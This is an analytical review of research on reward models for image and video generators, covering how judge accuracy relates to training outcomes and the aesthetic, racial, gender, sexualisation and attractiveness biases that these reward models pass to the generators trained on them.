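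The evidence for reinforcement learning is much less encouraging. In *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an eight-billion-parameter reward model that writes a critique before scoring was about as accurate on Multimodal RewardBench 2 as Qwen3-VL-32B, at 64.2% against 64.1%. When each was used as the reward for training FLUX.1-dev, the smaller model raised the generator's score on UniGenBench++, which tests how well images match the prompt, from 61.0 to 70.3, while Qwen3-VL-32B raised it to 66.5. The category scores for the trained generators average only 67.9 and 64.6, so these totals may be too high, but the gap remains. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to noise, since a general-purpose VLM may give quite different scores to equally good images. However, their model was also more accurate than Qwen3-VL-32B on another benchmark, GenAI-Bench.

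A more accurate judge can provide a worse reward for training. Qwen3-VL-32B beats Qwen3-VL-8B by 4.7 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2, yet in *Trust Your Critic* (2026), training with the 8B model raised the GenEval score to 0.76, while training with the 32B model raised it only to 0.70. On the four other scores reported, each model was slightly ahead on two. These results are a reason not to choose a judge by size or accuracy alone, but they do not show that smaller judges are better.

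How a benchmark counts ties can also change which judge ranks best. On MJ-Bench's alignment test, HPSv2.1 was the most accurate of six judges when ties were left out, but it came last when ties counted as errors. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on feedback from each of the six judges, and people ranked the version trained with HPSv2.1 best for fit to the prompt.

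Su and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison. Their two versions of Qwen3-2B had identical preference accuracy and differed only slightly and inconsistently in best-of-n selection, but in reinforcement learning, one raised GenEval scores and the other lowered them. Yang and colleagues also found that DiT-Reward and HPSv3, trained on the same preference data, pushed a generator towards different faults. Text reward models can have the same problem. In *R-Align* (2026), two of them had similar benchmark accuracy, but training with one improved a language model and training with the other made it worse.

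A likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes the generator's outputs, whereas a benchmark counts errors on a fixed set and best-of-n selection picks from a small fixed set. During training, a consistent error that affects few benchmark pairs can affect a growing share of the outputs, while many random errors may largely cancel out. Developers choosing a reward model for training should therefore try it in a short training run and have people judge the results.

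## Which styles and moods do reward models favour?

The LAION aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so its scores reflect taste alone. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the predictor's origins, used it to score about 330,000 artworks, and checked which images remain when developers use it to filter training data.

### The taste of the LAION predictor

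Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher who founded the non-profit LAION, built the predictor by himself from three collections of ratings. About 60% of the 428,632 images come from AVA, an archive of photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language site for photography contests. Contest voters gave each photograph about 210 ratings on average. Another 34% are early AI-generated images. A group of 294 AI enthusiasts rated these, and the 50 most active supplied 87% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 6%, which LAION added to teach the predictor about lettering. Outside AVA, most images have only one rating. (The figure of 176,000 ratings that Black and colleagues give matches the AI-generated part alone.)

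Schuhmann chose the predictor's network by looking at its results and chose the mix of data by his own "subjective taste", but nearly all the ratings came from other people. Taylor and colleagues' claim that the predictor follows the taste of one white, Western man is therefore only partly true.

DPChallenge voters judge each photograph against a contest theme. The researchers who compiled AVA found that scores were lower in contests on themes such as fear, and that photographs on which voters disagreed tended to be unconventional. The LAION predictor learned only from each photograph's average score, without the theme or the spread of votes, so it could have learned to mark down frightening pictures in general, including the best ones.

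LAION's most selective dataset requires a score of 6.5, so Taylor and colleagues counted the artworks that reach it. They used 81,444 mostly modern, mostly Western works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes had median scores of 5.9 or a little higher. Abstract paintings had a median of 4.9, and none of the 4,968 reached 6. Of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, 208 reached 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479. Taylor and colleagues call this a bias towards realism, but Impressionist works scored as well as Realist ones, so the scores seem to depend on whether a picture shows a recognisable scene.

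They also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's 13,054 images of Islamic art or its 6,191 images of art from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in these results. However, the museum's European sculpture and decorative arts did almost as badly, with one image in 37,709 reaching 6.5 and a median of 4.72, compared with 4.71 for the African, Oceanian and ancient American department. Much of the gap may therefore be between paintings and photographs of objects. A fairer test of cultural bias would compare works of the same kind, such as Persian and European miniatures. Whatever the reason for the scores, filtering a dataset at 6.5 removes the Islamic and African works.

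LAION has published about 1.2 billion images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5, along with a subset of about 625,000 that score 6.5 or more. Captions that mention women, Hindus, Buddhists or Christians are more common in the subset than chance would predict, while those that mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims are less common. Some of the counts are very small (only 20 captions in the subset contain "lesbian"), and a search for "white" must also match captions about things like white flowers. The captions also don't indicate why an image scored as it did. Portraits score well, so if portrait captions say "woman" more often than "man", the same pattern would appear even if the predictor took no account of sex.

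### Prompts that ask for an ugly picture

Unlike the LAION predictor, most reward models also receive the prompt, so they can make the mistake of scoring a beautiful image higher when the user asked for an ugly one. Guo and colleagues tested this with 300 captions from COCO and 12 visual qualities from VisionReward's checklist, such as lighting, colour and emotion. For each caption they picked two to four qualities at random and had a VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, rewrite the caption to ask for the bad end of each. One example in the published data, *aas benchmark 2*, starts from a plain caption about a toilet in a bathroom stall. The rewritten prompt asks for the same scene with no light or shadow, flat surfaces and a random, unfinished look.

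A generator made one image from the original caption and another from the rewritten caption. Each reward model scored both images against the rewritten caption. Qwen3-VL judged which image fitted that caption better, and Guo and colleagues dropped the ties. In the table, MPS is the reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on MHP.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, not fine-tuned | 96.5 | 0.89 |
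| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 91.3 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 85.3 | – |
| PickScore | 85.1 | 0.71 |
| HPS | 83.5 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 76.2 | 0.71 |
| MPS | 70.6 | 0.58 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5 | 0.53 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1 | 0.39 |

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret than they look. Generators usually did roughly what the rewritten prompt asked, so the uglier image was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten. (This share follows from the accuracies and F1 scores that Guo and colleagues report.) A rule that always picked the uglier image would be about 90% accurate, more than PickScore and about the same as CLIP.

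AUROC avoids this problem. It is the chance that a model favours the uglier image more strongly in a pair where that image fits better than in a pair where the cleaner image does, and guessing gives 0.5. On this measure ImageReward is level with PickScore and ahead of HPS, although its accuracy is lower than theirs. But the cleaner image was the right answer in only 20 to 35 pairs, so each AUROC could be off by about 0.1. BLIP's F1 score is too low to be consistent with its accuracy on the same pairs, so one of its figures is probably wrong.

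The same VLM wrote the prompts and produced the labels, which could be a serious weakness. Guo and colleagues checked the labels against human judgements and found strong agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect). GPT-5-Chat's judgements matched the labels 85.3% of the time. The true figure may be a little higher, because Guo and colleagues counted its ties as votes for the cleaner image.

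PickScore matched the labels about as often as GPT-5-Chat did, so Guo and colleagues' conclusion that reward models "perform very poorly" at this task is too broad. Their result for HPSv3, however, is too extreme for these problems to explain. HPSv3 scored the cleaner image higher in about 60% of the pairs where the uglier one was the right answer. When one prompt asked for poor lighting and a noisy, low-quality picture, it gave the clean image 11.56 and the requested one 0.17. The clean image's greater general appeal outweighed the other image's better fit to the prompt.

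Several features of HPSv3's training data could have caused the failure. Annotators were told to look beyond the prompt, and the filter for agreement removed many pairs on which tastes differed. Ma and colleagues also discarded every real photograph that their own aesthetic predictor scored below 4.0 before choosing the best of the rest, so dark or blurred photographs may rarely have served as examples of quality. It isn't clear how much of the failure comes from preference training, because Guo and colleagues used CLIP and BLIP as their untrained comparisons, while HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL.

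### Sad faces, blurred photographs and old paintings

In a second experiment that isolates emotion, HPSv3 scored the same face 14.6 when happy, 12.8 when sad, 11.4 when angry and 10.6 when afraid. The scores appear on the conference poster for *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The 4-point gap between happy and afraid is large, since HPSv3's scores for ordinary generated images have a standard deviation of about 3.

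When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 picked the angry face over the happy one 19% of the time. It was right 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness. HPSv2 did much better on the same three emotions, at 70%, 64% and 88%, and BLIP scored 96%, 79% and 95%. ImageReward was close to chance on anger and fear but reached 77% on sadness. The happy face seems to be the original and the others edited copies, so editing flaws may have lowered the edited faces' scores. But such flaws should also have lowered HPSv2's accuracy, and it still usually picked the right face. This supports the finding from the 300 prompts that HPSv3 has the strongest bias. The bias is separate from the preference for attractive faces that Mannering and colleagues measured, because the faces compared here show the same person.

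Guo and colleagues also scored real photographs from AVA and about 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS dataset. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while images from Google's generator Nano Banana averaged 12.1. Some reward models scored the LAPIS paintings lower than images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL·E mini, two early generators. Deliberately blurred or ghostly photographs also scored far below most generated images.

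This evidence is weaker because scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable and reward models have seen few old paintings in training. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the second problem but argue that the harm is the same whatever its cause, because a generator trained on the score will learn to avoid any style that scores badly. That argument is reasonable up to a point, but it depends on how reward models score a generator's imitation of the style, which the 300 prompts come much closer to testing.

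### What happens to the generators

A reward model's aesthetic preferences matter most if a generator trained on it stops following instructions. Guo and colleagues gave several generators original prompts and rewritten versions that asked for images with certain qualities spoiled. They then measured how much worse the second image looked, using HPSv3's score for the original caption and a VLM's rating of the qualities meant to be spoiled. A larger drop on either measure means that the generator followed the rewritten prompt more closely.

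| Generator | Preference training | Drop in HPSv3 score | Drop in VLM rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Starting point for the next two | 3.2 | 1.09 |
| DanceFlux | DanceGRPO | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| PrefFlux | Pref-GRPO | 2.8 | 1.03 |
| Flux Krea | Its makers' own narrower taste | 4.4 | 1.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point for the next two | 5.2 | 1.31 |
| The same, trained on GenEval | Flow-GRPO, object checks only | 4.9 | 1.26 |
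| The same, trained on PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 2.8 | 1.12 |
| Nano Banana | Not given | 9.4 | 3.26 |

DanceFlux fits the paper's thesis best. In about 64% of cases, its image from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than its ordinary image did. When asked for a negative emotion, it tended to produce a neutral or happy face. The poster also compares it with Flux Krea on prompts for political art, such as a soldier kneeling under a blood-red sky. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's more polished version higher in all 20 pairs tested.

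The two trained versions of Stable Diffusion give the cleanest comparison, because they share a starting generator and a training method but differ in the reward. Training on GenEval's object checks hardly changed how the generator responded to requests for ugliness, while training on PickScore nearly halved the drop in HPSv3 score that those requests produced. This suggests that the damage comes from rewarding taste rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But the VLM's measure fell only from 1.31 to 1.12, which suggests the generator kept most of its ability to make an ugly picture on request. PrefFlux lost even less. Flux Krea did better than Flux Dev, but it started from an earlier, unaligned version of Flux, so the difference may have little to do with its preference training.

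Training on PickScore had this effect even though PickScore itself usually picked the requested ugly image, probably because training prompts mostly ask for ordinary pictures. For those, a polished look almost always earns a higher reward, so the generator can learn to apply it to everything. PickScore's ability to recognise exceptions helps little if the training prompts contain hardly any.

### Brightness, detail and colour

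Reward models also favour different styles. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of an image. They made 16 candidates for each image, picked the best and worst according to a reward model, and trained the generator on these pairs with a form of Diffusion-DPO. They did this for each of nine reward models with two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. Training with HPSv2 led to bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, while training with PickScore led to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones.

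*Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the study, measured the difference by having two VLMs rate the trained generators' images out of 100.

| Generator and judge | Brightness: HPSv2 / PickScore | Composition: HPSv2 / PickScore | Colour: HPSv2 / PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet, GPT-4 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 83.0 / 75.0 | 81.3 / 70.6 |
| BrushNet, Qwen3-VL | 83.8 / 82.6 | 88.3 / 86.5 | 85.6 / 82.5 |
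| FLUX.1 Fill, GPT-4 | 76.6 / 76.1 | 74.5 / 73.5 | 71.0 / 69.8 |
| FLUX.1 Fill, Qwen3-VL | 82.8 / 82.5 | 85.8 / 85.5 | 81.7 / 81.4 |

HPSv2 is higher in all twelve comparisons, so the direction of the gap is reliable, but its size varies too much to rely on. GPT-4's colour gap on BrushNet is more than three times Qwen3-VL's, and every gap on FLUX.1 Fill is about 1 point or less.

Yuan and colleagues' data suggest that PickScore may have hardly any bias towards bright or muted images, although they say that it has the opposite bias to HPSv2. They had GPT-4 rate 1,000 preference pairs from each reward model's training set. In HPSv2's set, HPDv2, the preferred images scored higher than the rejected ones by an average of 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In PickScore's set, Pick-a-Pic, where people chose between images for their own prompts, the differences were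 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. The ratings of the trained generators don't settle the matter, because there are no figures from before training. PickScore's images could look muted only in comparison with HPSv2's. In the final settings for BrushNet, the learning rate for HPSv2 was also 100 times that for PickScore, so if the ratings come from those runs, PickScore may have changed the generator less.

Whether a reward model's bias does harm depends on the generator, so a reward model that helped one generator may spoil another's pictures. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, and training on HPSv2 made them garish. On one benchmark, GPT-4 gave BrushNet an overall rating of 79.4 before training, 79.9 after training with HPSv2 and 82.7 after training with PickScore. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer pictures, and it scored slightly higher with HPSv2 (84.7) than with PickScore (84.2).

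### Is a universal standard of taste reasonable?

People arguing about these biases often fail to distinguish between a user who asks for a castle without mentioning style and one who asks for a gloomy, blurred castle but gets a bright, sharp one.

Guo and colleagues accept that a look most people like is a sensible choice when the prompt leaves the style open. The remaining objection is that the output becomes too uniform. As the example of the warm and cool portraits showed, training can turn a modest majority preference into nearly all of a generator's output, when such a preference only justifies showing a look often. Taylor and colleagues therefore want developers to replace a single aesthetic score with measures that describe different tastes. Filtering raises a further problem, since a generator trained on few abstract works may draw them badly even when a user asks for one.

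A user who asks for a gloomy picture has said what they want, so the majority's taste is no reason to override the request. Guo and colleagues consider two other defences of doing so. One is safety, but a sad face or a dark street harms nobody, and developers can block dangerous content without treating gloom as a fault. The other is that their prompts ask for technical flaws rather than art. They reply that only one of their 12 qualities, clarity, could count as technical, and that photographers blur pictures on purpose. They also point out that an image editor that refused to blur a photograph would be absurd. The toilet prompt still reads like a list of defects, and few people would write it. The problem may therefore be rare in practice, but that doesn't justify overriding the request. Nano Banana's results also suggest that a generator can make both attractive and ugly pictures on request,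 so obeying unusual prompts need not worsen its results on ordinary ones.

Their larger claim is that users will adapt to the generator, an effect they call "reversed alignment". People who keep getting polished pictures may come to think that good pictures look like that, and their later choices may then train the next reward model. This is plausible, but the experiments on reward models and generators don't test it. A test would need to follow users over time to see whether their preferences narrow.

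Other critics doubt that a generator should match human taste even if developers could measure it perfectly. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that we don't want AI to be fully aligned with us on aesthetic value. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, gives a historical reason. A reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have given Manet's *Olympia* a low score, and new movements in art have often begun with pictures that people disliked. But most disliked pictures do not start a movement, and no one in the 1860s could have labelled the ones that would. The argument therefore doesn't give developers a better reward to train on, but it is another reason to make generators follow explicit requests, so that artists can ask for work that breaks with current taste.

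## Do reward models treat race and gender neutrally?

A neutral reward model would give the same score to two pictures of a doctor that differ only in the doctor's race or gender, unless the prompt specified either. In April 2026 Abdel Magid and colleagues tested several widely used reward models, and none met this standard. They first compared scores for matched images, then optimised images for a higher score and checked how the people in them changed. Cai, Qiu and colleagues had already found racial and gender preferences in the datasets behind HPSv2 and PickScore, and had traced their effect on a fine-tuned video generator. The two studies' results differ on which race HPSv2 favours, and the favoured gender varies between reward models.

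### Scores for matched images

The scoring test used three collections of matched images. CausalFace contains synthetic faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. SocialCounterfactuals shows people in various occupational settings, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and surroundings. Each reward model scored the images against prompts such as "a photo of a trustworthy person" or "a photo of a nurse". Most of the adjectives came from lists psychologists use to study stereotypes.

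For each reward model, collection and prompt, Abdel Magid and colleagues fitted the regression

score = β₀ + β₁ race + β₂ gender + β₃ (race × gender) + error.

The scores were first rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The number β₂ measures the gap between women and men, and β₃ measures how much that gap differs between races. A β₂ of −0.3 means that women score 0.3 standard deviations lower than men. For a neutral model, β₁, β₂ and β₃ would all be close to zero.

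Of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps, an average of 27.4 named an occupation. The gaps correlate with US labour statistics, as men and women each tend to score higher for jobs held mostly by their own gender. But men also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs held mostly by women, while women did not score higher for jobs held mostly by men. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where a uniform or workplace helps to show what the person does.

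This pattern may come from CLIP's training data rather than from people's preferences. Several of these reward models are built on CLIP, and if most pictures captioned "nurse" in that data show women, CLIP will associate the word with women before the reward model is trained on any preferences.

To compare races, Abdel Magid and colleagues ranked the images in each matched set by score and averaged the ranks. HPSv2 (called HPS in the paper) and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest. The order was the same for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", so these models seem to score pictures of White people higher in general rather than link White people with good qualities. VQAScore followed a more conventional stereotype, ranking White people highest for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones. CLIP generally ranked Black people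 last.

Ranks don't show the size of a gap, and the sizes varied. This limitation is less serious because group-relative training can amplify even a tiny gap if it is consistent. The images are a bigger problem, because matched images often differ in earrings, facial hair or background as well as race. Image generators also made all three collections, and if they drew White faces slightly better, even a reward model that scored quality accurately would give those faces higher scores. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes a cleaner method, which edits only the face in a real photograph. It tests VLMs that answer questions, such as what salary a pictured person should get, but its images would suit reward models too.

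MJ-Bench included an earlier test of this kind. Chen and colleagues edited pictures of people in 80 occupations and 60 fields of study to vary their age, race, gender and other traits, then measured how often each model gave two versions nearly the same score. PickScore did so for 31.0% of pairs, ImageReward for 40.9%, HPSv2.1 for 55.0%, CLIP for 57.4% and GPT-4 with vision for 79.0%.

This isn't a reliable ranking of fairness. The small VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B had the top score, 83.7%, but it was close to guessing when asked which of two images fitted a prompt, so it may give most images similar scores. PickScore has the opposite problem, since it tends to score any two images further apart than other models do. People also compared bias in the six generators that Chen and colleagues had trained on different judges' feedback. They ranked the generator trained on HPSv2.1's feedback second best,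 ahead of the one trained on feedback from GPT-4 with vision, although GPT-4 had done much better on the scoring test.

### Sexual content

Abdel Magid and colleagues ran the optimisation tests with ReNO, the noise optimisation method described earlier, using three one-step generators and 100 updates per image. One set of prompts combined two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 everyday situations, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". A classifier checked each image for sexual or otherwise unsafe content before and after optimisation.

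Optimising for PickScore raised the rate of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. This was the largest increase of any reward tested, including a control that measures only fine detail and was not learned from data. The worst combination was PickScore with the generator PixArt-α, at 25 points.

The classifier has four levels, and Abdel Magid and colleagues counted everything above "neutral", so some of the increase may be mild. The classifier might also rate the same clothing as more sexual on a woman, so they also measured bare skin as a share of the visible person, excluding the face. PickScore increased this share 2.3 times as much for women as for men, so bias in the classifier can't explain the whole difference. In their examples, people end up with less clothing and in sexualised poses that the prompt did not mention.

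PickScore probably learned this from Pick-a-Pic. The audit that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset, *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), also found pornography and many sexualised images of women in random samples of the training data. Even the prompt "An asian woman" had produced sexualised content. If users who generated such images tended to pick the more revealing one in each pair, PickScore would have learned to score more revealing images higher. Kirstain and colleagues warned that unsafe images could bias their data. Retraining PickScore without those images would test this explanation.

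Researchers find it hard to stop using a standard dataset. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) used prompts from HPDv2 in its user study to spare participants Pick-a-Pic's violent and sexual content, but still trained its generator on Pick-a-Pic to keep the comparison with earlier methods fair.

### From non-White to White

The other optimisation test used prompts that don't mention race or gender, such as a photo of a doctor working in a hospital. One-step generators seldom produce a varied set of people from such a prompt, so Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for starting noise that would make the generator draw, say, a Black female doctor from the neutral prompt. They then optimised that noise for a higher reward and classified the person again. This is similar to when a user wants a better version of a picture they like and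 would expect to see the same person.

The apparent race or gender of the person in the image often changed. Of the images first classified as non-White, an average of 89.2% became White with HPSv2 as the reward, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Those first classified as White nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of women into men, and CLIP more than 26%.

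Another possible explanation is that the starting noise was unusual and almost any change to it would bring back the generator's usual White doctor. Abdel Magid and colleagues partly address this with a run that lowered the reward instead of raising it. Non-White people then mostly kept their race, and with HPSv2 and ImageReward some others became Black, so the direction of the change matters. But if the reward favours White people, lowering it pushes away from them, which could hide any drift back to the usual output. Random changes of the same size would be a better control.

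The race classifier is also built on CLIP. It compares an image's CLIP embedding with average embeddings of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own race and gender, and picks the closest of eight groups. These are plain portraits, while the generated images show people at work, so a change in lighting or setting might alter the label. The search for starting noise used another version of CLIP, which could have favoured images that CLIP classifies as Black or Asian more readily than a person would. The 36.2% figure is the least certain because CLIP was also the reward in that case. Classifier error alone seems unlikely to explain the 89.2% figure, and the published examples show obvious changes of race, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

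Noise optimisation also differs from fine-tuning because it applies up to 100 updates to a single image. One-step generators are compressed copies of slower ones and may have their own biases. The 89.2% describes where HPSv2's gradient leads from a non-White starting image, so it does not predict how many White people a fine-tuned generator will depict. Fine-tuning can also change who appears. After Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned one generator on HPSv2.1 and another on PickScore, the faces were younger and more often female.

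### From preference data to video

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) looked for bias in preference pairs, in the reward models trained on them, and in a video generator trained with those reward models. They built each prompt around one of 42 verbs, such as "bake" or "read", that earlier research had linked with a gender or an ethnic group. A prompt might ask for a person, or an East Asian person, baking cookies in a cozy kitchen. Three VLMs voted on the gender and ethnicity of the person in 16 frames of each video. In a check of 400 videos, the resulting labels matched the majority of three human annotators 99% of the time for gender and 83% for ethnicity.

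The study has four main measures.

- Gender balance is (men − women) / total. It runs from −1, where everyone is a woman, to +1, where everyone is a man.
- Ethnic deviation is a group's share of the videos minus the share it would have if all groups appeared equally often.
- Diversity is 1 − Σ(share²), the chance that two randomly chosen videos show people from different groups.
- Stability is the share of a video's frames whose label matches the label for the whole video.

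The evidence of bias in the datasets is weak. Cai and colleagues compared pairs of images, one showing a man and the other a woman, to find which gender annotators preferred for each verb. Annotators preferred men for 18 of 26 verbs in HPDv2 and women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. If each verb were equally likely to favour either gender, splits at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and 48% for Pick-a-Pic. The study also reports that White people account for 43% of the ethnic preferences in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. We can't tell whether annotators favoured White people or just saw a lot of them, because we don't know how often the rejected images showed White people.

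Cai and colleagues used FLUX to generate 100 images for each combination of verb, ethnicity and gender, then had reward models score them against prompts that didn't mention gender. On average, HPSv2.0 scored images of men 0.60 standard deviations higher than images of women. CLIP, the model HPSv2.0 was fine-tuned from, scored women 0.07 higher, so the preference for men must come from the fine-tuning. HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored women 0.10 and 0.12 higher, but neither differs significantly from CLIP.

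They then trained a small video generator on each reward model for 200 steps, following the gradient of the score. The table shows their results converted to percentages. They built the last two reward models in the table to prefer one gender.

| Reward used in training | Score gap, men minus women | Men in the videos | White people in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | – | 90% | 89% |
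| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |
| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% | – |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% | – |

The percentages of men come from prompts that name an ethnicity but no gender, and the percentages of White people come from prompts that mention only "a person".

The race column differs from the published account, which says that HPSv2.1 reduced the dominance of White people. Cai and colleagues define ethnic deviation relative to an equal share among seven groups, but their figures add up only if they counted just the groups that appeared in each generator's videos. Four groups appeared before training, so an equal share was 25%, and White people's deviation of 0.64 means a share of 89%. After training with HPSv2.1, only White and Middle Eastern people appeared, which raised the equal share to 50%. White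 people's deviation therefore fell to 0.43 even though their share rose to 93%. None of the three reward models changed the White share by more than four percentage points, and the changes in diversity were not statistically significant.

Training made the portrayals steadier. The share of videos with the same gender label in every frame rose from 88.5% to 98.3% after training with HPSv2.0. For ethnicity labels, the share rose from 56.7% to 70.5% with HPSv2.0 and to 83.3% with HPSv2.1. Cai and colleagues argue that this entrenches bias, since a stereotype looks more natural in a smooth video than in one where the person's face keeps changing. That is a fair concern about HPSv2.0, but steadiness isn't in itself a sign of bias, because portrayals also became steadier with HPSv2.1 and PickScore, which made the gender balance more even. Sharper faces could also make the labels more consistent,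 because each frame would be easier to label.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

Both studies find that preference-trained reward models respond to race and gender when the prompt doesn't mention them. They also agree that HPSv2 prefers men, at least in version 2.0. Abdel Magid and colleagues don't distinguish between versions 2.0 and 2.1, which matters because version 2.1 pushed the video generator toward women.

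Two studies disagree about how HPSv2 treats race. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that it ranks White people highest, while Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 scores them lowest of seven groups and Middle Eastern people highest, with a gap of very roughly half a standard deviation. HPSv2.1 also scored White people below average, so the model version can't explain the conflict, but differences between the images may. When a prompt names an ethnicity, FLUX may also change the clothes, the kitchen or the light, and HPSv2 may be scoring those changes. Close-up faces remove most of these differences, but they are also less like the pictures HPSv2 was trained on. Until someone runs both sets of images through the same model, HPSv2's preference for White people is better established for the matched sets than for pictures in general.

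Noise optimisation with HPSv2 turned most non-White people White, but fine-tuning a video generator hardly changed the share of White people it drew. These results are compatible, because the video generator already drew White people 89% of the time, which left little room for an increase. The groups that were rare at the start may show the effect better. Before training, only 12 of the generator's 420 videos showed a Black or East Asian person, and none did after training with either version of HPSv2, but 12 is too few to be sure.

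A reward model's measured gender gap poorly predicts how much training on it will change the share of men a generator produces. HPSv2.1 scores women only slightly higher than men, yet in Cai and colleagues' experiment it lowered the share of men by 29 points, more than the model built to prefer women did. The direction of the change can also vary. T2V-Turbo, a published video generator trained on HPSv2.1 and two video-and-text models, produced men 92% of the time, compared with 88% for the generator it was built from. The additional rewards or other details of the training must have outweighed the effect of HPSv2.1 seen in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

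### Can new preference data correct the balance?

Cai and colleagues tested whether they could control the bias by changing the preference data. They made 2.94 million pairs from their FLUX images, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same activity. They labelled the man as preferred in every pair of one dataset and the woman in every pair of the other. They then added 537,660 pairs without faces from HPDv2 to each dataset and fine-tuned CLIP on each.

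Both reward models learned the intended preference and shifted the video generator's output accordingly. The share of men in the videos rose from 90% to 98% with the model that favoured men and fell to 65% with the one that favoured women. With the second model, the share fell to 55% in videos of East Asian people but only to about 70% in videos of Black people. This is good evidence that preference data can cause gender bias in a generator, because the two datasets differed only in their labels. It is less convincing evidence that preference data can remedy the bias, because men still outnumbered women by almost two to one even when the data were completely one-sided rather than balanced. The study also did not measure whether video quality suffered.

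Training a reward model on balanced data to make it neutral would leave the generator's existing bias unchanged. Cai and colleagues object that a neutral reward would reinforce the bias, but in the formula for the ideal trained distribution, p*, each image's old probability is multiplied by e^(r/β). If men and women score the same, a generator that draws 90% men will therefore continue to do so. To reach an even split, the reward must make women nine times as likely relative to men, which requires a score gap of β ln 9, or about 2.2β.

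Cai and colleagues suggest mixing pairs won by men with pairs won by women until the output is balanced. Under the formula, no single mixture will work everywhere. With β = 0.1, the gap needed is 0.22, so under the Bradley–Terry model women would have to win about 55% of the pairs. With β = 1, they would have to win 90%. Cai and colleagues' own training doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the same problem is likely to arise. A developer would need to find a new mixture for each generator and each training setting. Someone also has to decide what the right balance is, and Cai and colleagues recommend consulting the people affected. They warn that the same technique could be used to exclude a group on purpose.

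Counting people also doesn't show how a generator portrays them. PickScore improved the video generator's gender balance, raising the share of women from 10% to 31% of the people shown. In the noise optimisation tests, however, PickScore sexualised women more than any other reward did. Neither study checked for both effects in the same generator, so a developer who uses PickScore to get more women into the output should also check whether the output sexualises them.

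## Why do attractive faces score higher?

In October 2026 Mannering and colleagues traced the effect of facial attractiveness from human raters to leaderboards, reward models and generators. The raters favoured attractive faces, as did four of the five preference models tested, and generators guided by these models produced such faces more often.

### How people rank faces

Mannering and colleagues recruited 47 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and had them rank images of faces. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were photographs of celebrities from the public collection CelebA-HQ. They then rated how attractive each face was, and faces rated more attractive tended to rank higher.

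When Mannering and colleagues compared only the photographs with one another, the attractive faces still ranked higher. Generation errors can't explain that preference, because a camera doesn't misshape eyes. They could explain the previous result on its own, since a badly drawn eye makes a face both less attractive and technically worse, so someone who judged only technical quality would still seem to favour attractive faces. People also tended to rank attractive generated faces above unattractive real ones.

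The control isn't perfect, because a flattering studio portrait may be a better photograph as well as a picture of a more attractive person. None of the photographs had CelebA's "blurry" label, but that label is unreliable. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) compared the labels on 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces and found that "blurry" was the least consistent of the 40, though some copies may really have differed in sharpness. The participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have given higher ratings to faces they had just placed first.

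Favouring an attractive face is a mistake when people are asked which picture has higher fidelity, but not when they are asked which one they like better. Mannering and colleagues tried both wordings and found less bias when they asked about fidelity than about aesthetic preference. This matters for reward models because the annotators for most preference datasets are instructed to judge at least partly on appeal. Participants who took longer also showed less bias, but the sample was too small to be sure.

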